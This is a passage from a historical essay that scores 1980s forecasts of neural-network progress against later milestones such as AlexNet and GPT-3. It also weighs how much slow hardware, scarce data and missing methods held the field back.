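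Other methods then overtook neural networks in much of AI. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that a history written in the early 2000s would have put more emphasis on techniques such as support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, because many successful applications of the time relied on them. Schmidhuber is a neural-network researcher who openly promotes his own group's work, so he had no reason to play down the field's record.

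### Speech recognition

Winning the main contests in a field is a higher standard, because a network has to beat methods that specialists have spent years improving. By February 2009, no network had done this in vision or language. McClelland (2009), in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, reported steady progress, including a network that matched people at judging whether a photograph contained an animal, when the people saw it only very briefly. But he didn't think anyone would claim human-like performance in the everyday tasks that he and Rumelhart had listed in the 1980s, such as recognising objects and understanding language.

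Speech recognition was the first field to change. Later in 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to identify phonemes in a standard set of recordings. It got 23.0% wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. The improvement was modest and the test was small, but the gains were larger on ordinary conversation. Hinton, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2012) collected results from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. On recorded telephone calls, a network trained on 309 hours of speech got 18.5% of the words wrong. The older statistical method got 27.4% wrong when trained on the same speech, and needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

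The DARPA panels expected important uses in speech soon after 1994, so their forecast was 15 to 18 years too early. Kurzweil thought in 1992 that speech-recognition algorithms needed only faster computers, but these results took another 17 to 20 years, and the algorithms had changed by then.

### AlexNet

The best-known success came in image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran an annual contest. Each program could learn from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, many as similar as two breeds of terrier. It then had five guesses at the category of each of 150,000 new pictures, and a picture counted as an error if all five were wrong.

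In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. Networks had won image contests before, including a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which one set of networks made fewer mistakes than people did. But the 11-point margin in 2012 was hard to dismiss, and ImageNet was much larger and more varied than the earlier contests.

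The network, later known as AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and 650,000 units in eight layers, five of them convolutional like those in LeNet-5. Krizhevsky split it across two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards because one card's three gigabytes of memory couldn't hold it. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could get better results simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and larger collections of pictures.

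The contest entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. A single network of the basic design had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

Six operations per weight for each example, the rule that worked for NETtalk, gives far too low a figure for AlexNet's training compute, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times on one picture. The total can be worked out from the size of the layers:

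1. Processing one picture takes about 725 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, or 1.45 billion operations. The convolutional layers contain only 4% of the weights but do 92% of this work.
2. Training on a picture takes about three times as much computation as processing it, or 4.35 billion operations.
3. Ninety passes through 1.2 million pictures make 108 million presentations.
4. The total is 4.7 × 10^17 operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

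The two cards ran at roughly a third of their theoretical maximum, which would have been about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in five and a half days. Training AlexNet took about 16 million times as much compute as NETtalk's first experiment, although both networks trained for only a few days. The complete contest entry took several times as much compute as AlexNet alone.

### Why Waltz's 2012 is not a clean hit

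Waltz said that hardware to match the brain would be affordable by 2012, and in 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest. The matching dates are less impressive when one compares the machines. The winning network used two GTX 580 cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, each card has 512 arithmetic units that each do two operations per step, at 1.544 billion steps a second. That makes 1.58 trillion operations a second per card, or 3.16 trillion for both, which is about 10^14 bits a second at 32 bits per operation.

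Waltz's figure for the brain was 7.2 × 10^19 bits a second, about 710,000 times more. At roughly $500 each, the cards also cost far less than his $20 million. The table compares the cards' speed with several estimates for the brain. In a more recent estimate, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, drew on more than 30 experts and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

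| Estimate | Speed needed to match the brain | How much slower AlexNet's two cards were |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | 3 times |
| Open Philanthropy | 10^15 FLOP/s | 320 times |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | 6,300 times |
| Schwartz, 1988 | 10^18 operations a second | 320,000 times |
| Waltz, 1988 | 7.2 × 10^19 bits a second | 710,000 times |

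Moravec's estimate was the closest, since the cards had about a third of the speed he thought a brain required. But he reached that figure by scaling up from the retina to the brain, and in *After Life*, Moravec (1989) described the scaling as a compromise between using neurons and using volume. His estimate would have been a third of the cards' speed if he had scaled by neurons alone, and 32 times their speed if he had scaled by volume alone.

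AlexNet also did only a small part of what a brain does, so a closer comparison is with the 10,000 MIPS that Moravec assigned to finding three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene. The trained network needed about 14.5 billion operations per second to process ten pictures a second, which is close to 10,000 MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. The tasks differ, but his scale for vision programs was about right in this case.

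Waltz's date coincided with a breakthrough he hadn't predicted. The hardware he described was not available at the price he gave, image recognition didn't require it, and he had expected useful programs to take until well beyond 2017. The same applies to Kurzweil's date of 2012, though his estimate for the brain was lower.

### General-purpose language systems

AlexNet could only sort pictures into categories. GPT-3, a network that OpenAI built to predict the next fragment of a text, was much more general. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could translate, answer general-knowledge questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each task. A user described the task in words, usually with a few examples. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a later system of the same kind, and millions of people began to use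 it. A reasonable date for general-purpose language systems is therefore 2020 for the research result or 2022 for the product.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. The rule of six operations per weight for each fragment works well here, and gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Running the finished network takes far fewer, about 350 billion per fragment. At ten fragments a second, that is 3.5 trillion operations a second, again about a third of Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain. But training the network would have taken 1,000 years on a machine with Moravec's full 10 trillion operations a second, and less than four days on one with Schwartz's 10^18.

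GPT-3 is also evidence against some of Waltz's doubts about learning. Waltz wrote that researchers could build human-level machines only if they found ways to fill enormous memories with important material, which he thought would require adequate artificial senses. GPT-3 acquired its knowledge from text alone. Waltz also doubted that a random network could become a whole mind. GPT-3 started with random weights, and its designers chose how to arrange its layers but did not divide it into modules for grammar, facts and arithmetic. It did not become a whole mind, but it came much closer than Waltz had expected from this method.

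### Human-level ability

The highest standard has no agreed test. Some people compare AI systems with professionals at work done on a computer, while others also expect them to learn a new job over months or work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Waltz expected intelligent machines to seem alien and to outdo people in some ways, as pocket calculators already did. Systems with such uneven abilities are hard to place on a single scale, and people who judge them on different tasks can reasonably disagree.

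McClelland set a demanding standard for success. He told a story about a bridge player who noticed an expert lingering to watch an apparently easy hand, guessed that it hid a danger, and changed his plan. A bridge program of the time couldn't have used that clue because it had information only about the cards. McClelland estimated that computers would reach 10^18 operations a second before 2030 and that "maybe by then" they could capture the full range of human thought, though he added that speed alone would not be enough. The supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022, but the rest of his forecast remains open.

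Moravec's forecasts for robots are easier to check. In *After Life* he wrote that small computers took a good fraction of an hour to recognise objects or plan a route across a room, and that a practical robot would need at least a thousand times as much power. He expected computers that powerful to be cheap by 2000, in time for his general-purpose robots. By 1998 AI programs had about 500 times as much power, almost exactly on schedule, but the robots did not follow, and machines that can do a wide range of household jobs are still rare in 2026.

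Moravec's later milestones held up better, though the technology was different from what he expected. He had expected robots to rehearse in simulation by about 2020. In 2018 OpenAI researchers trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn a block in a real robot hand, though their simulator had none of the general household knowledge that Moravec wanted. He also thought that by 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" from the traditional AI industry. In 1989 he had compared what neural networks learned to the conditioning of slugs, but the closest product on sale in 2026 is a large neural network.

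### The dates scored

The table compares each forecast with four dates: 1996 for the cheque reader, 2012 for the main contests, 2020 (GPT-3) for general language systems, and 2026 for human-level ability. A minus sign means the forecast date was too early, and a plus sign means it was too late. Where a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint. Using ChatGPT instead of GPT-3 would subtract two years from each figure in the language column. Errors in the last column are minimums, because human-level ability may not have arrived yet.

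| Forecast | Date | Cheques (1996) | Contests (2012) | Language (2020) | Human level (2026 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1974, hardware | 1984 | −12 | −28 | −36 | −42 or more |
| Moravec 1978, hardware | 1988 | −8 | −24 | −32 | −38 or more |
| DARPA study, hardware and important uses | 1994 | −2 | −18 | −26 | No forecast |
| Jastrow, hardware and intelligence | 1990s | −1 | −17 | −25 | −31 or more |
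| Widrow 1988, useful applications | 1998 | +2 | −14 | −22 | No firm date |
| Moravec late 1970s, hardware | 2000 | +4 | −12 | −20 | −26 or more |
| Researchers in the Los Angeles Times, major change in computing | 2008 | +12 | −4 | −12 | No forecast |
| Moravec 1988, supercomputer | 2010 | +14 | −2 | −10 | −16 or more |
| Waltz and Kurzweil, processing speed | 2012 | +16 | 0 | −8 | −14 or more |
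| de Garis, hardware | 2009–2019 | +18 | +2 | −6 | −12 or more |
| Waltz, memory | 2017 | +21 | +5 | −3 | −9 or more |
| Kurzweil, memory | 2019 | +23 | +7 | −1 | −7 or more |
| Moravec 1998, hardware | 2020s | +29 | +13 | +5 | −1 or more |
| Moravec 1988, $1,000 computer | 2030 | +34 | +18 | +10 | Open |
| Waltz, first machine taught for 20 years | 2037 | +41 | +25 | +17 | Open |
| Moravec 1998, humanlike competence | 2038 | +42 | +26 | +18 | Open |
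| de Garis, brainlike use of the hardware | 2029–2049 | +43 | +27 | +19 | Open |
| Moravec 1991, robots that reason | 2040 | +44 | +28 | +20 | Open |
| Kurzweil 1990, Turing test | 2020–2070 | +49 | +33 | +25 | Open |

Most of these dates were predictions about hardware, so judging them by when neural networks succeeded tests a claim the forecasters didn't make. Judged that way, the hardware dates from 2010 to 2017 all fall within five years of the contest victories. But with four events to choose from, almost any date between 1990 and 2025 is close to one of them.

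The forecasters who gave a separate date for intelligent behaviour look worse on the first three standards. They assumed that useful programs would come long after the hardware, and chose dates around 2040. Networks won the main contests on machines far slower than Waltz, Schwartz or Kurzweil thought necessary to match a brain. The dates around 2040 may still prove accurate for human-level ability, which is mostly what these forecasters were trying to predict.

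One forecast was about neural networks themselves. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that scientists in the field were convinced it would dramatically change computing "in the next two decades". That meant by 2008, only four years before the contest victories. The forecast was a journalist's summary of what enthusiasts believed, with no calculation behind it.

### The rival positions scored

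The DARPA panels and the start-ups were right that narrow applications would not need a computer as powerful as the brain, but wrong about how soon anything larger would follow. For example, DARPA hoped that by about 1994 networks would approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, which has roughly a billion connections. A Google team trained a network of that size in 2012, 18 years later. But DARPA had announced less than half the annual funding the panels recommended.

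McCarthy was right that faster machines would not be enough without new ideas, since AlexNet and GPT-3 both used techniques that nobody had in 1988. His claim that a 1970s computer would be sufficient is harder to judge. If a PDP-10 could do a million of AlexNet's operations a second and had somewhere to store the weights, it could classify a picture in about 24 minutes, which supports his view that an old computer can run a good program slowly. But finding those weights on the same machine would take about 15,000 years, so researchers could not have produced the program, at least with this method, on the computers he thought adequate.

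Minsky and Papert's warning that a network can do well on a small task and fail on a larger version of it held up in some cases. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only 9% of the time. Later systems reduced the problem by writing out intermediate steps or using a calculator. The results went against Minsky and Papert on the broader question of whether one mechanism could work across very different tasks, which Papert had doubted. Brown and colleagues tested eight networks, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and found that the larger ones generally did better across such tasks.

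Brooks's forecast fit the 1990s and early 2000s well. Neural networks found modest uses after the excitement faded, and other methods became more fashionable. But he expected researchers to work out the separate processes of intelligence one at a time. Instead, after 2009, the same basic method of learning by backpropagation produced the best results in speech, vision and language within little more than a decade. The networks for each were arranged differently, so he was partly right to see separate problems, but the networks had far more in common than he expected.

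## Was slow hardware what had held neural networks back?

Slow hardware was probably the largest obstacle, but not the only one. Around 2010, graphics cards let researchers train much larger networks, and one trained with ordinary backpropagation soon read handwritten digits as well as any other method. But that network also relied on a training technique from the 2000s, and the later success with photographs needed a collection of labelled pictures that didn't exist before 2009. Better methods and more data often required extra computation too, so it is hard to tell how much each of the three contributed.

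### Training on graphics cards

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) measured how much faster a graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 280, could train a network than a dual-core processor running the faster of two highly optimised software libraries. Their networks learned to model unlabelled pictures one layer at a time. This method doesn't use backpropagation, but its arithmetic is similar.

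| Weights in the network | Processor, time per million examples | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Larger networks gained more because they kept all 240 of the card's small cores busy. Programmers also had to avoid moving data on and off the card. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of a million numbers each, the whole job took about 20 milliseconds, and the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training. Networks in which each hidden unit saw only one patch of the picture gained less, about tenfold, because the work consisted of many small calculations.

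Published networks of this type had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights. Raina and colleagues could train one with 96 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. They expected larger networks to be more useful but measured only speed, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra size improved the results.

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), from a group in Switzerland, supplied some of that evidence a year later. The group used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. More complicated methods held the records, and plain backpropagation seemed to work badly in networks with many layers. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that these networks had not been trained for long enough.

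Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It trained for just under five days on a GTX 280 graphics card and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. A difference of four digits could easily be chance, but a plain network had at least matched the more specialized methods. The card was about 40 times faster than the group's ordinary processor, on which the same training would have taken more than six months.

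This is close to running a 1980s method unchanged on a computer a million times faster, which would be the fairest test of McCarthy's view that speed was not the problem. The card corrected up to five billion weights a second, about 250,000 times the rate of the VAX that Sejnowski and Rosenberg timed. The units used an S-shaped function, and training started from small random weights, as in 1986. But Cireşan and colleagues made one important addition, a program that rotated, stretched and warped all the training digits before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice.

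In 2003, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units got 1.6% of the test digits wrong when trained without warped examples and 0.7% when trained with them. The much larger networks of 2010 lowered the error to 0.35%. These results suggest that, on this task, the warping and the extra computing power each roughly halved the error.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that advances in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms. Their experiment is good evidence that people had given up on plain backpropagation too early. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because networks were already reading digits commercially in the 1990s. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) describes a further improvement from combining several networks, each given digits with different corrections for slant and width.

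### What researchers remember

Many people who worked in AI before 2010 now blame slow computers for having held neural networks back. Most of them gave this explanation only after neural networks had succeeded, and their figures are impressions rather than measurements.

Danny Hillis said in 2016, in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, that his Connection Machine had been too slow for neural networks by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". He thought modern systems used "pretty much the same algorithms". The lower figure is about right for AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues' program trained 40 million connections a second on the Connection Machine, or about 240 million operations a second. AlexNet's two graphics cards did about a trillion operations a second in practice, roughly 4,000 times as many. Even the higher figure is too low for GPT-3, because a computer a million times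 faster than the Connection Machine would have needed about 42 years to train it.

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told Biewald (2020), in *Singularity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that he and his fellow graduate students at Berkeley built a neural network after Hinton visited, in 1981 as Norvig remembered it. It learned the two-input task that a perceptron without hidden units can't do, and then something a little harder. They ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, but it never settled on an answer, and they returned to rule-based methods. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, quotes Norvig as saying that with modern computing power it "probably would have converged after five seconds".

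Norvig may be right, since two days of computing in 1981 would take very little time now. But a network can also fail to converge because of a programming error or badly chosen initial weights, and extra speed doesn't fix either. A faster computer would have let the students find out within minutes and try again. Moravec thought computing power helped research in general in this way. Norvig ranked computing power first among the reasons for the later success, ahead of larger data sets and better algorithms.

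In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton gave three causes: computers had been thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets had been hundreds of times too small, and researchers had started training from poor initial weights. Gao's *A brief history of deep learning* attributes a similar list to him, but with computers millions of times too slow and data sets thousands of times too small. It also includes a fourth cause, the wrong choice of activation function, the rule a unit uses to turn its total input into an output. As with Hillis, the size of the shortfall depends on what a faster computer was supposed to achieve.

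Two older AI researchers gave Wenz similar explanations in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* (2017). Patrick Winston of MIT said there were "no impressive results until computers grew up", which he said had happened in the previous ten years. This overlooks the cheque reader of 1996, an impressive result from before that period. Nils Nilsson of Stanford credited large databases as well as computer power.

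In 1981, before neural networks succeeded, Marvin Minsky explained that he had given up the idea of a large random network after the 1950s partly because it might need thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford to build. He had also considered that it might be a bad idea.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

An experiment with a small network gives better evidence that ideas were missing. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network to read digits from American postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 digits, each a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misclassified 5% of the test digits.

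The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022. He could not get the original digits, so he shrank MNIST images to the same size, and had to guess some details that LeCun's group had not published. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. Karpathy then changed the method step by step without making the network larger.

| Version | Training digits | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
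|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Rerun with the old methods | 7,291 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Newer measure of error | 7,291 | 87 | 4.4% |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 | 3.6% |
| Also digits shifted by up to one point | 7,291 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Also dropout and a newer activation function | 7,291 | 32 | 1.6% |
| Old methods, more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.7% |
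| Newer methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout, the method in the sixth row, switches off some units at random during training, which discourages a network from memorising individual examples. Together the newer methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, while more data alone removed about a third. A researcher in 1989 who knew these methods could therefore have built a much better digit reader on the same workstation.

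However, both improvements required more computation. The newer methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the original workstation. With the larger data set, Karpathy went through 50,000 digits 100 times, or five million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original experiment. At the 1989 speed, this would have taken roughly three months.

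Karpathy also knew in advance which methods would work. Researchers had found them by trying many possibilities, and each trial on a slow computer took days instead of minutes. He thought someone sent back to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

The experiment covers only digit reading, where careful design could make up for a lack of computing power. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, 1989) reported a 1% error rate for a related network when it was allowed to leave about 9% of the digits for a person to read. The network's structure was "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". Norvig recalled researchers discussing what to change for a single difficult digit in the collection. Such hand-tuning would have been much harder with a thousand categories of photograph.

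### Activation functions and initial weights

Two of the causes on Hinton's list affect how well backpropagation works in a network with many layers. The slope of the standard S-curve is never more than 1/4, so each layer tends to weaken the error signal on its way back. If the weights don't make up for this, a signal that goes through eight layers shrinks to at most (1/4)^8, or about 1/65,000, of its original size, and the first layers hardly learn.

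AlexNet used a simpler activation function, the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so it doesn't weaken the signal. In a test on small pictures, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with these units reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with S-shaped units. A faster computer can also provide this kind of gain. At one doubling every two years, hardware takes about five years to become six times faster.

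The results of Cireşan and colleagues show that S-shaped units could work in deep networks. One of their networks had nine hidden layers of 1,000 units and still got only 0.44% of the digits wrong. Their initial weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, which sounds like an arbitrary choice but suited the size of the network. The typical change in the signal from one layer to the next is roughly the size of the weights, times the slope of the curve, times the square root of the number of units:

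- With 1,000 units per layer, the result is 0.029 × 1.14 × 31.6, or about 1.04. The signal stays almost the same size.
- With 100 units per layer, it is about 0.33. After nine layers, only one 20,000th of the signal is left.

The calculation applies only at the start of training, when the units are near the steepest part of their curves. It shows that the right initial weights depend on the size of the layers, so a researcher who used the same range in a smaller network could easily have concluded that deep networks don't work. The hardware of the 1980s didn't prevent anyone from working this out, but researchers who could train only small networks had less reason to, and each failed attempt took them days.

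### ImageNet

Photographs are much more varied than digits, and a large network can memorise a small collection of them without learning to recognise anything new. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she noticed that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied collections. In 2007 she began ImageNet, which eventually had 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 categories.

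Li had labelled Caltech 101 herself. For ImageNet, she planned to find pictures with Google's image search and pay Princeton students to check them, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, reduced the time to two years, with three people checking each picture.

ImageNet was useful only with a method that could learn from it. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. As Hinton explained in his lecture, a support vector machine learns only one layer of weights and can't develop several layers of features from the data. The breakthrough came when a large neural network learned from the same pictures.

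Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network like AlexNet in the early 1990s, even with a big enough supercomputer, because he wouldn't have had enough pictures. This is probably true, though labelling them would have been less of a problem than the 18-year estimate suggests. AlexNet's basic version used only 1.2 million pictures, which Li's students could have labelled in about a year and a half, assuming the time is proportional to the number of pictures. Finding that many would have been harder, because few people had digital cameras then and Google's image search didn't start until 2001.

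### Training AlexNet in 1997

The same question can be asked about the computer. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, did 1.3 trillion operations a second on the Linpack test, and training AlexNet takes 4.7 × 10^17. If the machine had run the training program at 30% of its Linpack speed, the calculation would be:

**4.7 × 10^17 ÷ (0.3 × 1.3 × 10^12) = 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days**

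| Computer | Operations per second in training | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| VAX 11/780 | 120,000 | 124,000 years |
| One ASCI Red processor, at 30% | 43 million | 350 years |
| Connection Machine, at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' program | 240 million | 62 years |
| ASCI Red at 3% | 39 billion | 20 weeks |
| ASCI Red at 10% | 130 billion | 6 weeks |
| ASCI Red at 30% | 390 billion | 2 weeks |
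| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | About 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The 30% is optimistic. Krizhevsky's program corrected the weights after every 128 pictures, and ASCI Red had more than 9,000 processors, so about 70 of them would have had to share the work on each picture. The processors would also have had to combine their corrections to 60 million weights every 1.4 seconds. At four bytes each, the weights take up 240 megabytes, but each pair of processors had only 128 megabytes of memory. Programmers would have had to divide the network between processors, and the constant exchange of data would have slowed the training.

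Hillis answered Amdahl's law by arguing that people use larger machines for larger problems, which keeps the extra processors busy. For AlexNet, that would mean processing more pictures before each correction. This wastes less time on communication, but the network may need more passes to learn as much. Even at 3%, the training would have taken less than five months, so a computer that could train AlexNet existed 15 years before AlexNet.

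But almost no one could use ASCI Red. It cost about $50 million and belonged to Sandia National Laboratories, which used it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. If it had a working life of four years, two weeks of its time cost roughly half a million dollars. Krizhevsky's two cards cost about $1,000, and he could run them whenever he liked.

This mattered because getting a network right takes more than one training run. Ten trial runs on ASCI Red, at two weeks each, would have occupied the whole machine for almost five months and used about $5 million worth of its working life. This fits well with Moravec's argument that AI advances with the machines an ordinary research group can afford. A forecast based on the world's fastest computer would have predicted AlexNet 15 years too early, even with the correct figure for AlexNet's training compute.

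A researcher in 1997 would also have had to believe in the method strongly enough to ask for the machine, and few did. Hinton said in his lecture that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. He showed his students a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, both experts in machine learning. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory explaining why large networks worked well, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Both predictions were wrong, and neither was about faster computers.

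Researchers had lacked confidence earlier too. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981 but abandoned it when their first attempt went badly. Hinton tried it again in 1985 and found it worked quite well. In an interview with Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, he said he had even withdrawn as an author of *Parallel Distributed Processing* just before publication, because he thought backpropagation "a silly idea" compared with another kind of network he had helped invent. Slow computers probably don't explain the whole four-year delay, since the method's best-known advocate had put it aside.

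In the interview with Biewald, both men recalled the same attitude in the 2000s. Biewald remembered the machine-learning researcher Daphne Koller telling him in about 2003 that neural networks were the best handwriting readers, but too improvised to be worth concentrating on. People who believed this had no reason to buy faster computers for neural networks. But plain networks had disappointed researchers for years, partly because computers were slow, so the hardware had caused some of the lack of belief.

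### The hardware lottery

In the essay that describes Google's cat-recognising network, Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are just as good. She calls this the "hardware lottery". In her account, neural networks lost it for decades. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors in common use were badly suited to them.

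The problem was the kind of computer as well as its speed. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows down the huge number of simple calculations in a neural network. Hooker adds that manufacturers had little reason to spend $30 million to $80 million developing a new chip while ordinary processors kept getting faster.

Graphics cards solved the problem by accident, since video game players had paid for their development. Software was also a barrier. Cireşan and colleagues noted that until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for anything else had to write the work as if it were drawing. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its cards. Earlier, the main AI programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, had suited logical rules much better than neural networks.

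The experiments of 2009 and 2010 show how much the type of chip mattered. Their speed-ups of 40 to 73 times equal between five and six doublings of computing power, or about 8 to 12 years of normal progress. An early forecaster who extrapolated from the speed of ordinary processors would have missed this jump. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware", and notes that the first perceptron machine stored its weights in motor-driven dials.

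Hooker is less convincing about the parallel computers of the 1980s. She says the Connection Machine and others like it favoured logic programs and were poorly suited to neural networks. But Hillis had neural networks in mind when he designed the Connection Machine, and Zhang and colleagues trained them on it almost as fast as on a Cray. Its design suited neural networks, but the machine was too slow and too expensive.

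Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Many ideas failed because they were bad, and it is easy to pick out the few failed ideas that later worked. Her more recent example is capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, which were difficult to train on chips built for standard networks. This shows how hardware can discourage work on an idea, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips.

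### Do better methods need larger computers?

Since 2012, better methods have greatly reduced the computation needed to train neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. On ASCI Red, that would cut the training time from two weeks to about eight hours. But the 2019 network's designers found its structure partly by automatic search, which meant training many candidate networks on computers that nobody had in 1997.

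Language models appear to have gained even more. By one 2024 estimate, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this saving. They tested the main innovations of the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold saving. Other improvements, which they estimated from published results, contributed less than another factor of ten, so the total saving at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

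Most of the rest came from an innovation that saves more as models grow. Before 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3, processes all the words of a training text at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage increased with the amount of computation. When they extended this trend to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a saving of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on extending measurements from small models to much larger ones.

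Karpathy found something similar when he replaced the convolutional network in his digit reader with a tiny transformer of about the same size, which did worse. He also noted that several other important inventions of the previous 33 years help only in much larger networks. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1989 and tested it on the computers available then could reasonably have abandoned the idea.

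## How much credit the forecasters deserve

Computing power mattered a great deal, as Moravec and Hillis had expected. Some readers conclude that Moravec in particular foresaw what would happen, while others think he predicted human-level AI for 2010 and got it wrong. They disagree partly about what he wrote.

### What Moravec predicted for 2010

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, published an imaginary conversation set in 1988. In it, Moravec says that in his new book he projects AI as capable as a person by about 2010, and a fictional Yudkowsky replies that this sounds very hard to predict correctly. If Moravec had really made that forecast, he would have been badly wrong, because in 2010 neural networks had only just matched the best methods for reading handwritten digits.

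The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the charge uncharitable and probably a misreading. The essayist Gwern Branwen also defended Moravec. Jacob Cannell, another participant, cited a claim that the book's date for human-level AI was 2028.

They were arguing about the sentence in *Mind Children* that gives Moravec's two prices. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same pace, "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" would cost $10 million before 2010, in the form of a supercomputer, and only $1,000 by 2030, in a personal computer. A teraop is a trillion operations a second. Both dates are for computing power. Moravec wrote that a humanlike computer requires this much, which doesn't imply that it would be enough.

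Yudkowsky's reading is partly excusable, because Moravec used the same words for hardware and ability elsewhere in the book. On page 68 he wrote of "Human equivalence in 40 years", and his chart marks "human equivalence" once for a supercomputer and once for a personal computer. Christiano himself took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins of error.

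Moravec was clearer two pages later, where he described the robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038. He expected it to reason far better than a person, with senses and movements probably comparable to ours. The book therefore supports 2010 only as a date for expensive hardware, and about 2038 as the date for a machine that can do what people do.

Cannell also stressed Moravec's view that AI advances with the machines most researchers can afford, which makes the $1,000 computer the one that matters. Another participant noticed that this defence implies human-level AI should have followed fairly soon if 10,000 researchers had shared a trillion dollars' worth of computers in 2010. Each would have had $100 million worth, the price of ten of Moravec's supercomputers. Nobody ran that experiment, but the methods of 2010 still lacked so much that the researchers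 would probably have needed a good deal longer than Moravec's view implies.

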